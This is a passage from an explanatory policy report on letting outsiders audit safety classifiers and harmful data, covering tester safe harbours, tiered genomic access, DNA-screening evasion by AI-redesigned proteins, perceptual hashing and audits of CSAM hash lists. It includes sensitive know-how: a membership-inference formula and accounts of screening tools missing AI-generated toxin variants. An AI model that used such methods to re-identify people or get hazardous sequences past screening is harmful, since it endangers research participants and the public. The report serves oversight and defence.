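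Pfefferkorn repeated her call in *The New York Times* after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Newser quotes her demand that Congress hold immediate hearings. A commentary on her article, Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is very interested in making its model safer. Any safe harbour has this limit, since permission to test does not oblige anyone to test or to publish the results.

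No federal law protecting testers appears to have passed by early December 2026. Two related bills address other problems. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced one to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from AI training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data*. The other, the Safe Cloud Storage Act, limits the liability of cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. The Senate amended it on 20 May 2026 (Congress.wiki, 2026), and Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's "Approved Vendors" Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) reports that Congress has now passed it. The Act may make evidence easier to store, but it does not permit anyone to run tests on that evidence.

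Pfefferkorn's safe harbour would do little to help an auditor of detectors either. It would excuse a tester who creates an illegal image while probing a generator, but someone measuring how much CSAM a detector misses needs permission to use existing images.

### Do exemptions put the images in more hands?

Every exemption adds people who may see the images and, often, another copy that could leak. It also creates a job that an offender might try to get. Mithani reports fears that offenders would pose as safety staff to generate CSAM under legal protection. The Home Office was concerned enough about a similar risk to ask for the power to fine authorised testers who ignore their safety conditions.

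The Safe Cloud Storage Act shows how the group with legal protection can grow. It protects "approved vendors", which BillTrack50 summarises as cloud providers that meet set security requirements and have a contract with a law enforcement or prosecuting agency. Bureaucracy Times objects that no government body certifies these vendors, and that a contract and a notification letter are enough. If nobody checks compliance in advance, a vendor with poor security could go unnoticed until material leaks, even though the requirements may be strict.

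Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would keep out most impostors. But it would also let the company choose its own examiners, and an outsider who suspected the company of overstating its results would have no protection unless it agreed to hire them. The British scheme avoids this problem by having a minister choose, although a minister who wants good news about a new safety law is not wholly neutral in deciding who should test it.

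How much risk an exemption adds depends on what it permits. If auditors may take copies of the images away, the images can leak from a new place. If auditors may only give a classifier to a police force or hotline and receive error counts in return, no new copy is made and nobody new sees the images. Detectors can be tested the second way because police already hold suitable images. The Home Office's database holds millions of files from British investigations. A successful test of a generator, however, necessarily creates new material. The objection is therefore weaker against an exemption for testing detectors than against the two exemptions for testing generators, the one Parliament has enacted and the one Pfefferkorn has proposed.

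### What EU researchers can request from platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A national regulator first checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures platforms take against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, and the measures include content moderation, so a study of a platform's CSAM classifier should be eligible.

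It is less certain what data such a study could obtain. The detailed rules give data about content moderation systems as an example of what researchers may request. The Act's preamble also mentions data on the accuracy and testing of these systems, and even their training data, but in a passage about what regulators may demand. Researchers could reasonably ask for thresholds, internal test results, and the classifier's scores alongside human reviewers' decisions. A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security, and it would likely do so if researchers requested a list of items the classifier missed.

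The Act makes no exception to criminal law, so vetted researchers cannot use it to obtain the abuse images in a platform's test set and would have to accept the platform's labels. The Act also does not directly cover vendors such as Thorn, so a researcher would have to ask a platform that uses the vendor's tool, and the platform may know little about how the vendor trained it. The same large platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditors are entitled to the relevant data, but they too have no special right to hold CSAM.

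### Other hazardous material

Researchers who study terrorist content have far more freedom. In Britain, possessing a propaganda video is not in itself a crime. The Terrorism Act 2000 bans collecting, possessing or viewing information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Since 2019 it has recognised academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. Another law punishes people who circulate terrorist publications to encourage terrorism, or who are reckless about whether they do. EU rules on removing terrorist content exempt material shared for research. An outsider could therefore have built a test set for the Home Office's propaganda detector without special permission. Getting access to the detector would have been harder, because its developer kept the workings private.

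Laws on dangerous biology mainly restrict physical samples. American rules require registration to hold certain pathogens and toxins, or genetic material that could produce some of the viruses. However, the sequences of many of these organisms are in public databases, which is where NIST got the sequences for its DNA screening test. Export controls can restrict sending unpublished technical details abroad. Otherwise, researchers and companies mostly decide for themselves what to withhold, as SecureDNA did with its database.

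Tests of chatbots' weapons safeguards also depend heavily on company rules. American law punishes people who teach others to make weapons of mass destruction if they intend the lesson to be used for a violent crime or know that the learner intends this. An honest tester has no such intent, but may still break a company's usage policy and lose their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies protect good-faith testers from such reprisals. Companies can't, however, exempt testers from the criminal law on CSAM.

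Nuclear weapons knowledge is the exception, because the legal limits on it are as firm as those on abuse images. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. An auditor without a clearance could therefore create classified information on an ordinary laptop by writing accurate test answers. An auditor with a clearance and an official need for the information could lawfully do the same work in a government facility.

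## Can tiered access, as used for genomes, work for harmful data?

Geneticists also need outsiders to check their findings, but they cannot simply publish their data because it could expose the people it describes. Since 2007 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has shared such data through the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which links people's genetic data to their health and other traits. The European Genome-phenome Archive is a similar service. Both describe their studies openly but keep data on individual participants under controlled access, which means only approved people can get it, for an approved purpose and under a signed agreement. An auditor with that kind of access to a safety classifier's test data could check the labels and rerun the developer's test.

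### One request, step by step

Suppose a geneticist wants to check another team's finding that a gene variant raises the risk of heart disease. dbGaP's public pages list the traits the study recorded, but she must apply for the data itself. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* says that applicants must be permanent employees at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can use the data only in a project that such a person oversees.

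dbGaP sorts each study's participants by what they consented to. Some may have allowed any research and others only research on heart disease. According to NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), a help site from the NIH centre that runs dbGaP, these groups do not overlap, so the geneticist needs approval for every group to get the whole study. She describes her project in up to 2,000 characters and names her collaborators, a computing director who vouches for security and an official who can sign for her university. Collaborators at other universities must file matching applications of their own.

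The university's official approves the request first. An NIH data access committee then checks whether the project fits the participants' consent and whether the research could stigmatise a group. The committee can approve the request, reject it or send it back for changes. Requests often fail because the ethics approval is inadequate, the project does not match the consent, or the applicant has named the wrong people. If the committee approves, the geneticist can download the data and use it for a year. She must not try to identify participants or pass the data on, and she must report any breach within 24 hours. At the end of the year she either renews her access or closes the project and destroys her copy.

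None of these criteria depends on whether the original team would welcome a check of its work. The team's wishes may matter more in Europe, where the archive stores the files but the depositing institution usually controls access. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Access under Review*, warned that scientists who sit on the committee that decides access to their own data have a conflict of interest and may withhold it. A developer that chose who could test its classifier would have the same conflict.

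Software can do part of a committee's work. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* describes a list of 25 standard terms for what participants have agreed to, such as "disease specific research". Each dataset carries the terms that apply to it, and applicants choose the terms that describe their project. A program can then work out, for example, that a medical project may use data released for general research.

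*Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a program agreed with a human committee on all 51 requests. With so few requests, the true rate of disagreement could be nearly 6%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for false positives. The program also cannot verify the applicant's description of the project.

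### How many get in, and how long do they wait?

NIH received about 47,200 requests for restricted genetic data in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78% of them, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This high approval rate suggests that the committees mostly check that requests are in order and do not ration the data.

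Waiting times vary widely. In 2017 NCBI put the average committee review at two weeks. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 35 committee members around the world in 2022. Just over a third said their committee usually took less than a week, while 27% said a month or more. Members most often blamed delays on incomplete applications, then on the time taken to verify the researcher's identity.

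Review times at the European archive vary just as widely. A committee can take up to eight weeks to review a request for the patient data behind *Loss-of-function variants in the CAPN1 activator CD99L2 cause X-linked spastic ataxia*. Applicants usually hear within three weeks about the data behind *Embryonic origin of cancer in newborn twins*, and within six working days about the data behind *Evolving epigenomics of immune cells at single-nucleus resolution in children*.

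Applicants wait longer than these figures suggest, because their own institutions also have to review the paperwork. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, a 2019 paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz, put the whole process at two to three months on average and six in complicated cases. A geneticist can usually wait, since the data will be the same when it arrives, but an auditor who waited six months for test images might find that the developer had replaced the classifier.

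### When summary data stopped being safe

Genetic studies also produce summary data, such as how common each variant is among the patients. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that one person can be found in such averages, which geneticists had long assumed was impossible.

Their method needs the genetic data of the person in question, the pooled data, and data from a reference population of similar ancestry. At each site in the genome where people differ, the person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which gives a frequency Y of 0, 0.5 or 1. The method compares Y with the variant's frequency in the pool (M) and in the reference population (P):

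D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

D is positive where the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. At a single site this means almost nothing, but the method averages D over all the sites and divides by the standard error:

T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

SD is the standard deviation and s is the number of sites. T should be close to zero for someone not in the pool and clearly positive for someone who is.

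Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the reference population, and a person with two copies joins a pool of 100 people. She raises the pool's expected frequency from 0.5 to 0.505, so D is 0.005 on average. Chance differences between the other 99 people shift its frequency by about 0.035, seven times as much. But over 10,000 such independent sites, the standard error of the average falls to 0.00035, and T comes to about 14, which chance alone would practically never produce.

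Homer and colleagues tested the method on real mixtures of DNA, using chips that read around half a million sites. They could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of a mixture. This is membership inference again, using published statistics instead of a trained model. If the pool consists of patients with a disease, finding someone in it reveals that they have the disease.

NIH reacted in August 2008 by moving pooled results from its public pages to controlled access. In 2018 it opened these results again for most of the studies it supports, according to University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018). Homer's method still worked, but NIH now gave more weight to what researchers lost when the data was closed. NIH's *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018) explains that the agency had come to see the privacy risk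 as low and the benefits as large. It kept restrictions for more sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits.

An auditor of a safety classifier would publish far less than a genetic study does. Two error rates measured on thousands of images reveal almost nothing about any one image, whereas Homer and colleagues combined hundreds of thousands of statistics. The risk rises if the auditor reports results for many small groups of images or releases detailed numerical features of each image. An offender who already had an abuse image might learn that the police had it too.

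### Who checks the data after download?

By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and recorded 38 violations, a rate of about 0.1%. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes each case. About a third of the violations began with mistakes by NIH. In one case, a software bug recorded a committee's rejection as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

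Most violations by users involved carelessness or projects that went beyond what the committee had approved. One researcher put data on a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. Another gave restricted data to a journal so its reviewers could check a paper, but the reviewers had no approval and had to destroy their copies. A similar system for harmful data would need a quick way to approve people who check an auditor's work, or nobody could examine the audit.

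In 14 of the 38 cases NIH suspended the user for a fixed period of between one and six months. It barred nobody permanently.

GAO counted another 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite the database in a publication, and eight of the 40 led to penalties. The total is close to the earlier one, although NIH was by then approving almost as many requests each year as it had in the whole period up to July 2018. GAO's report gives reason to doubt that researchers had become more careful. NIH learned of violations from users' own reports, whistleblowers and its reviews of progress updates, and it did not routinely check whether users encrypted the data or locked up their servers. The 0.1% rate therefore covers only the violations NIH found out about, and the true rate is probably higher.

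NIH has since tightened its rules. Users have had to meet a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST 800-171, from 25 January 2025, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*. Smaller institutions may struggle to meet its 110 requirements. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told the university's researchers in October that they had temporarily lost access to dbGaP while the university worked to meet the standard.

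In September 2025 NIH ordered its repositories to verify users' identities, log their activity and carry out audits. The repositories had to comply fully from 25 February 2026. GAO then marked its recommendation on monitoring as implemented. The logs record what happens on a repository's own computers, but they contain much less information about a copy on a university's server.

In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classified a generative model built from controlled data as a derivative of that data. Researchers may share such a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete it when the project closes. NIH describes these restrictions as temporary while it considers how to prevent models from leaking their training data. In December, NIH (2025) asked for comments on a broader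 policy for all its controlled data on human participants.

The rule covers generative models, and most safety classifiers are not generative. If a similar rule applied to classifiers, a developer could train one on controlled data but could not sell it to a social network. An auditor who retrained a classifier would also have to delete the new version at the end of the project, so nobody could compare it with later versions. A repository of harmful data would need a separate rule for models that developers plan to deploy.

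Approved users can break their agreements, as happened at UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. In April 2026 it found its data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. Nobody had hacked UK Biobank; it said in *A message to our participants* that it had supplied the data to researchers at three academic institutions, whose access it then suspended. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data.

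The listings did not include names or addresses, according to a government minister quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026). UK Biobank has warned that outsiders might identify participants who post their family history online. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March had already found dozens of leaks of UK Biobank data through GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

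UK Biobank already required researchers to work on its own cloud platform, but after the listings appeared it paused access and limited which files they could export. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) argues that vetting people and institutions is not enough and that such reactive measures do not solve the underlying problem. UK Biobank could cut off the three institutions, but it needed Alibaba and two governments to get the listings taken down. If someone had bought the data, suspending the sellers would not have recovered it.

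### A trial with hazardous sequences

DNA screening provides the closest test so far of tiered access to harmful data. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether screening software would recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. According to heise online's *Study*, the team, led by Microsoft researchers, generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems, which missed some of them.

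The developers then updated their software, and in a larger second test it flagged all but about 3% of the harmful sequences, according to Briefly's *Biothreat hunters catch dangerous DNA before it gets made*. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they could not say how many of the variants would really be dangerous.

Other scientists would need the sequences and code to check these results, but the same files could help someone get past a screening system. *Science* published the paper, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, took charge of the sensitive files. Microsoft's announcement of the study describes tiers from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the files for. A committee of biosecurity experts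 at IBBIS decides who gets access, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS can also move material to a lower tier when the risk declines, much as NIH did with its summary data.

This arrangement lets outsiders repeat a safety test on data that is too dangerous to publish. They would still need the screening tools, including the versions from before the update, and the developers control those. IBBIS is also not fully independent, because it produces its own free screening tool and one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of the paper. If the developer of a rival tool applied for the files, the committee would face the kind of conflict that Shabani and colleagues described in genetics.

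### Should biological data have security levels?

IBBIS controls the files from one study, but in February 2026 researchers proposed in *Science* a system for grading biological data more generally. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Level 0 would cover most biological data and carry no restrictions. The higher levels would cover data that could teach an AI model what makes viruses dangerous, and the strictest controls would apply to data on human viruses that scientists have made more harmful.

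The aim of tiered access to harmful data is to limit what AI models can learn. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggested leaving data on viruses and toxins out of the training sets for biological design tools, and controlling access to the tools themselves. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that filters on a model's inputs and outputs are poorly suited to biology, and instead proposes checking users' identities, as banks do with their customers.

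Graded access levels have several weaknesses. Much of the data on viruses is already public and cannot be recalled, so restrictions would mainly affect new data. They could also slow the response to an outbreak, when laboratories need to share results within days and even a two-week committee review would be too slow. The controls could also shut out scientists in poorer countries, whose institutions may lack the staff and computing that reviewers expect. NIH's experience suggests that political limits can follow as well. GAO reports that in April 2024 NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from China, Russia and four other countries.

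Someone would also have to decide which level each dataset belongs to. Wheeler and colleagues found that screening tools already give conflicting results for some regulated organisms. Assigning datasets to levels would be harder, because the danger depends on what a future AI model could learn from the data. NIH changed its mind twice about genomic summary statistics, which involve a simpler risk.

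The proposal is more convincing for the top levels than for the middle ones. Few laboratories produce data on enhanced human viruses, and few others need it, so a slow review at the top would delay little research. Each lower level would cover many more datasets and users while preventing less harm.

### How far does the comparison with genomes go?

Access controls on genomic data protect consenting research participants from being identified. Abuse images harm the victim each time someone views them, and hazardous sequences cause harm when someone uses them. Some of the controls are therefore much less effective for harmful data.

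| Control used for genomes | Abuse images | Hazardous sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Remove names before sharing | Viewing the image still does harm | The sequence is just as dangerous |
| Allow only uses that participants consented to | Victims gave no consent, so a public body must set the limits | Experts must set the limits |
| Vet the applicant and the purpose | Helps, but does not make possession legal | Essential, since the danger depends on the user |
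| Let approved users download | Usually illegal | Reasonable for the lower tiers |
| Suspend users who break the rules | Too weak on its own | Too late if someone has misused the data |
| Publish summary results | Yes | Yes, without a list of what the tools missed |

Removing names provides much of the protection for participants in genetic research. A buyer of the leaked UK Biobank data would still have had to work out who the participants were. A leaked abuse image does its full harm at once, and someone who obtained a hazardous sequence would need only the skill and equipment to use it. Committees that control access to genetic data can also use participants' consent as a written standard. A committee for abuse images would have to write its own standard, and could reasonably seek advice from survivors' groups.

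Deleting harmful data at the end of a project is also less useful than deleting genomes, because people can remember what they saw. A geneticist will not remember half a million data points from each of a thousand people, but someone who has seen an abuse image may remember it for years, and a biologist who has learned why a sequence escapes detection will still know it after deleting the file.

Genomic data and harmful data also differ in how many violations an access system can tolerate. If one approved request in a thousand leads to a violation, a repository that approves 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of at least one. NIH can tolerate this risk because most of its known violations were minor and it could usually get the data destroyed. For the most dangerous biological data, a single serious violation could outweigh all the benefits of giving researchers access. A committee could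 reduce the risk by approving very few people, but they would probably come from the same small group as the developers.

Terrorist propaganda fits the genomic model better, because a British university could lawfully hold a test set for research under a signed agreement. A leak would do limited damage if the videos had already circulated online. The repository could use a more restricted tier for the list of videos that a classifier missed.

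Only the parts of the genomic system that govern people and decisions carry over to abuse images. An independent committee could publish its criteria, verify applicants' identities, set deadlines for its decisions and log every test. It would approve requests to run tests, while the police or a hotline would keep the images and return only the error counts. The committee could also adopt a standard list of permitted purposes, like the terms that genetic repositories use, so that an auditor could repeat an earlier test without negotiating with the police again.

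A test set also has to stay secret from the developers whose classifiers it measures. Genetic repositories become more useful as more researchers use them, but each additional user of a withheld test set makes it more likely that a developer will see the examples and train on them. A committee would have to refuse developers access, even though they may have the best scientific reasons for wanting it. It would also have to add new examples periodically, because developers gradually learn from repeated testing which changes raise their scores.

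## What can shared image hashes verify?

Child-protection groups compute a short code, called a hash, from each confirmed abuse image and give companies a list of the codes instead of the images. A company computes the codes of its users' uploads and looks for matches. An auditor can use the same method to search a dataset for known abuse images without opening any of them.

### From picture to code

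Cryptographic hashes, such as SHA-256, identify exact copies. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but changing even one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash. When a social network recompresses a photo, the new file's hash therefore no longer matches the original's.

A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes a simple version in which a program shrinks a picture, turns it grey and divides it into 25 squares. The program writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each that is darker, which gives a 25-bit code for the picture's rough layout.

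PDQ, which Facebook released as open-source software in 2019, produces a 256-bit code. The documentation for one implementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), gives the steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to greyscale.
3. Blur it and reduce it to a 64 × 64 grid of brightness values.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns, and keep the 256 numbers for the broadest patterns.
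5. Find the median of those 256 numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

Recompression mostly alters fine detail, which the program has already discarded, so nearly all the numbers stay on the same side of the median. A program compares two images by counting the bits that differ between their codes. Facebook recommends treating 31 or fewer differing bits as a match. The invented example below shows the first 16 bits of three codes.

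| Image | First 16 bits | Differences in these 16 bits | Differences in all 256 bits | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image on the list | 1011 0010 0111 0100 | – | – | – |
| Recompressed copy | 1011 0010 0101 0110 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Unrelated image | 0011 1100 1010 0101 | 8 | 128 | No |

These distances are typical. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) measured them on a million Flickr photos. On average, recompressed copies differed from their originals by about two bits and resized copies by about six, while unrelated photos differed from each other by 128, as random codes would.

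Police researchers have also tested PDQ on real abuse images. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) converted 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations, each to a randomly chosen file format. The new hash was within 30 bits of the original for 99.96% of the images, all but about 90. Outsiders can run their own tests of PDQ on lawful images because its source code is public. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, an older perceptual hash, is available only under a licence, mostly to organisations that deal directly with abuse material.

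Accidental matches are harder to rule out, because a service compares every upload with every hash on its list. Ten million uploads and a list of ten million hashes make 100 trillion comparisons. If the hashes of unrelated images were random, even that many comparisons would practically never produce a pair that differed by 31 bits or fewer. But real photos share features. Dalins and colleagues give the example of passport photos, which all show a head and shoulders against a flat background. Among unrelated pairs of recompressed Flickr photos, the closest pair differed by 64 bits, which is about twice the threshold but much closer than chance would explain.

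Ofcom shows two unedited pictures that look nothing alike but have the same code under NeuralHash, a perceptual hash developed by Apple. Nearly featureless images are especially prone to such collisions, so PDQ also gives each image a quality score, and operators can discard the codes of low-scoring images. To measure how often accidental matches occur, an auditor would have to compare a large set of harmless images with the real list, which requires the list owner's permission.

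### Who builds the lists, and who can use them?

The American clearing house, NCMEC, maintains a list of hashes of abuse images and videos. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* says technology companies can choose to scan their systems with it. Companies also supply hashes. Google's *Transparency Report* says the company creates hashes of new CSAM that it identifies and shares them with NCMEC for other providers to use.

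The British hotline, IWF, has its own analysts view and grade each item before it goes on its hash list, and a separate team reviews their decisions. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the analysts assessed 514,831 abuse images and videos in 2025. IWF's member companies use the list, and IWF uploads its hashes to the Home Office's police database.

The main shared list for terrorist content belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a consortium of technology companies that add the entries themselves. The list covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025), and members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, according to GIFCT (2026). No definition of terrorism is accepted worldwide, whereas reviewers of abuse images can at least apply a legal definition, so two GIFCT members could reasonably disagree about whether a video belongs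 on the list.

Researchers may find it hard to use these lists. Ofcom notes that private organisations run most of them and may charge fees, set conditions or turn applicants away. Even researchers who obtained a copy would see only hashes, and could not tell from them why an image was listed or whether it should have been. Checking an entry requires the original image, which is often illegal to hold. If the list's owner has not kept the originals, nobody can check old entries or recompute them with a better hash function.

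### The audit of NCMEC's list

In 2023 NCMEC invited bids for an independent audit of its list and chose Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large firms and did the work free of charge. Concentrix (2024) describes the audit as the first of any CSAM hash list. Its moderators reviewed all 325,885 videos and 213,037 images on the list, and two moderators independently judged each one against the definition in US federal law.

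Nine moderators did this at an NCMEC facility in Rochester, New York, between 16 October and 8 December 2023. NCMEC trained them to use its systems but gave no direction once the audit had begun. They confirmed 99.99% of the items and found 59 exceptions:

- 50 did not meet the legal definition
- 5 were cartoons or anime that did not meet it
- 2 were damaged videos that would not play
- 2 were sexual, but the moderators could not tell whether they showed a child or an adult

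NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

The audit is strong evidence that the list contained few obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about borderline cases. It required about 1.08 million reviews, or nearly 120,000 per moderator in eight weeks. To limit the strain, moderators spent only 40% to 65% of their working time on review. Assuming an eight-hour day, they had between four and six seconds per item, and most of the items were videos.

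The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already classified every item as CSAM, since their task was to agree or disagree with its assessment. An auditor could test whether this influenced them by secretly mixing in harmless images and counting how many they wrongly confirmed. Concentrix reports no such check. It reports only two items of uncertain age, which is surprisingly few given how often specialists disagree about the age of adolescents. NCMEC may have listed only clear cases, or the moderators may have accepted its classification when they were unsure.

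The audit covered only the images, so companies still have to trust that the hashes they receive were computed from those images and no others. It also did not cover entries added since 2023.

### Is three reviewers' agreement enough?

IWF has invited outside inspectors, led by a retired judge, to examine its hotline, but does not appear to have commissioned a complete review like NCMEC's. Hotlines mostly rely on checking items before adding them to the list. The usual standard is triple verification, in which three trained reviewers must agree that an item is CSAM.

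In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) found that practice varies widely. They interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, five of which run hash databases: IWF, GIFCT, Interpol, the Dutch police and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. NCMEC did not respond to their invitation. They did not reveal which organisation was which, to protect confidential procedures. In a blind review, reviewers cannot see how earlier reviewers voted.

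| Organisation | Reviews required | Blind? | Database size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | Yes | 2–10 million |
| B | No set number; members can dispute entries | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three, and only for severe abuse of children under 13 | No | Under 500,000 |
| D | One or more, depending on the content | Sometimes | 2–10 million |
| E | Two, reduced from three | No | Over 10 million |

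Organisation E dropped the third review after an internal evaluation found that it added little. Each extra review also exposes another person to the image and takes time away from the backlog. The 14 experts split evenly on whether two reviews or three should be the norm.

A third review helps more if reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently accepted 5% of harmless images, all three would accept only one in 8,000. But an adult who looks young enough to fool one reviewer may well fool all three. Reviewers who can see each other's votes are even less independent.

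Rottier and colleagues tested this with the Dutch National Police. One expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos, and two more then classified them again as CSAM, animal pornography or other. On the first 1,000 items, the two could not see earlier votes, and they agreed on 89.4% of the files (kappa 0.67). On the other 1,031 they could, and agreement rose to 97.1% (kappa 0.89). Some of the improvement may have come from reviewers following their colleagues, as one admitted to checking the others' answers when in doubt.

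When votes were visible, at least one of the three experts still disagreed on about 8% of the files. The police had chosen the files to cover a range of ages and severity, so disagreement on a typical batch could be higher or lower. Experience evidently does not remove the disagreement, since these reviewers classify abuse images for a living and their blind kappa still falls within the range that Kloess and colleagues found among less specialised coders.

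Age was a common reason the experts gave for disagreeing, but the most common was that one reviewer recognised an image as part of a known series. Under Dutch law, an image that looks harmless by itself can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series that contains explicit abuse. A reviewer or auditor who hasn't seen the series would reasonably call the image harmless, so an auditor who rechecks a list needs the case history as well as the images.

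The reviewers tended to choose "other" when they were unsure. This keeps doubtful images off the list, but also some real abuse images, particularly those of older adolescents. An audit like Concentrix's, which covers only images on the list, cannot detect these omissions.

### Complaints about GIFCT's database

A wrong entry can affect people on every service that uses the list. Ofcom lists adding inappropriate content as one way to corrupt a hash database, and cites a 2022 BBC report on accusations that the subscription site OnlyFans had conspired to blacklist its rivals. Adult performers who used competing sites alleged that social networks hid their content because someone had put it in GIFCT's terrorism database. OnlyFans rejected the accusation.

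A performer in that position can compute the hashes of her own pictures but cannot look them up in a closed list. She would have to ask a member company or GIFCT to check, and trust its answer.

A GIFCT working group has since reviewed what belongs in the database. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, the group worked with START, an American terrorism research consortium, to recommend ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to implement the recommendations during 2025. Better criteria should reduce future mistakes, but someone would have to check the existing entries to find past ones, as Concentrix did for NCMEC.

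### Can the public check a secret list?

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic checks that would let members of the public verify some properties of a hash list without seeing it. The checks are meant for end-to-end encrypted services, where the company cannot read messages or photos and so cannot match them against a list in the usual way. In 2021 Apple proposed a system that would find matches in users' iCloud photos without revealing the list to users or the other photos to Apple. Critics feared that a government could pressure Apple into adding political images to the list, and that users would have no way to know.

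The first protocol shows that outside groups have approved the list. Suppose five child-protection groups each hold part of a signing key, and any three can together produce a valid signature. Each group checks the list and, if satisfied, signs with its part. Anyone can then verify the combined signature, known as a threshold signature, without seeing the list. If the company later adds an image of its own, the signature will no longer match, and the company will have to persuade three groups to sign the new list.

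The second protocol lets the company prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list. A journalist could ask about a well-known protest photo, for example. If GIFCT's database had supported such proofs, the performers could have asked about their own pictures without having to trust the answer.

Under the third protocol, users eventually learn that their files matched, so someone whose files matched by mistake could at least complain. The notice is delayed because telling a suspect immediately could spoil a police investigation.

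None of these protocols proves that the images behind the hashes are CSAM. A signature shows that three groups approved the list, but they may have checked it carelessly, made the same mistakes about people's ages or given in to pressure from the same government. Proofs of absence cover only the images that someone thinks to ask about, so a wrongly listed family photo could stay on the list indefinitely. Users are notified only after the company has seen the file. Scheffler and colleagues write that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

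The protocols nevertheless go further than most earlier work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, identified 82 systems in which users must trust something the company holds, such as a secret list. Only about half mentioned transparency, and only four included a concrete way to achieve it. The survey also describes a method by Bartusek and colleagues for proving that a list contains no more than a stated number of entries. Such a limit would stop a company from quietly expanding a list of half a million abuse images into a general censorship tool, but the company could still replace entries.

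### Searching training data without looking at it

Outsiders have used hash lists to test a claim that developers seldom document well, namely that a training set contains no abuse images. LAION-5B is a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web, and parts of it went into training the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it using four methods:

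- PhotoDNA, to find known abuse images, including slightly altered copies
- cryptographic hashes, to find exact copies
- a nearest-neighbour search, which looks for images whose numerical descriptions are close to a given image's
- machine learning classifiers, to pick out likely abuse images

He found many hundreds of known abuse images. The search also produced many new candidates, which outside organisations then verified.

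According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images. They reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could and puts the total at over a thousand.

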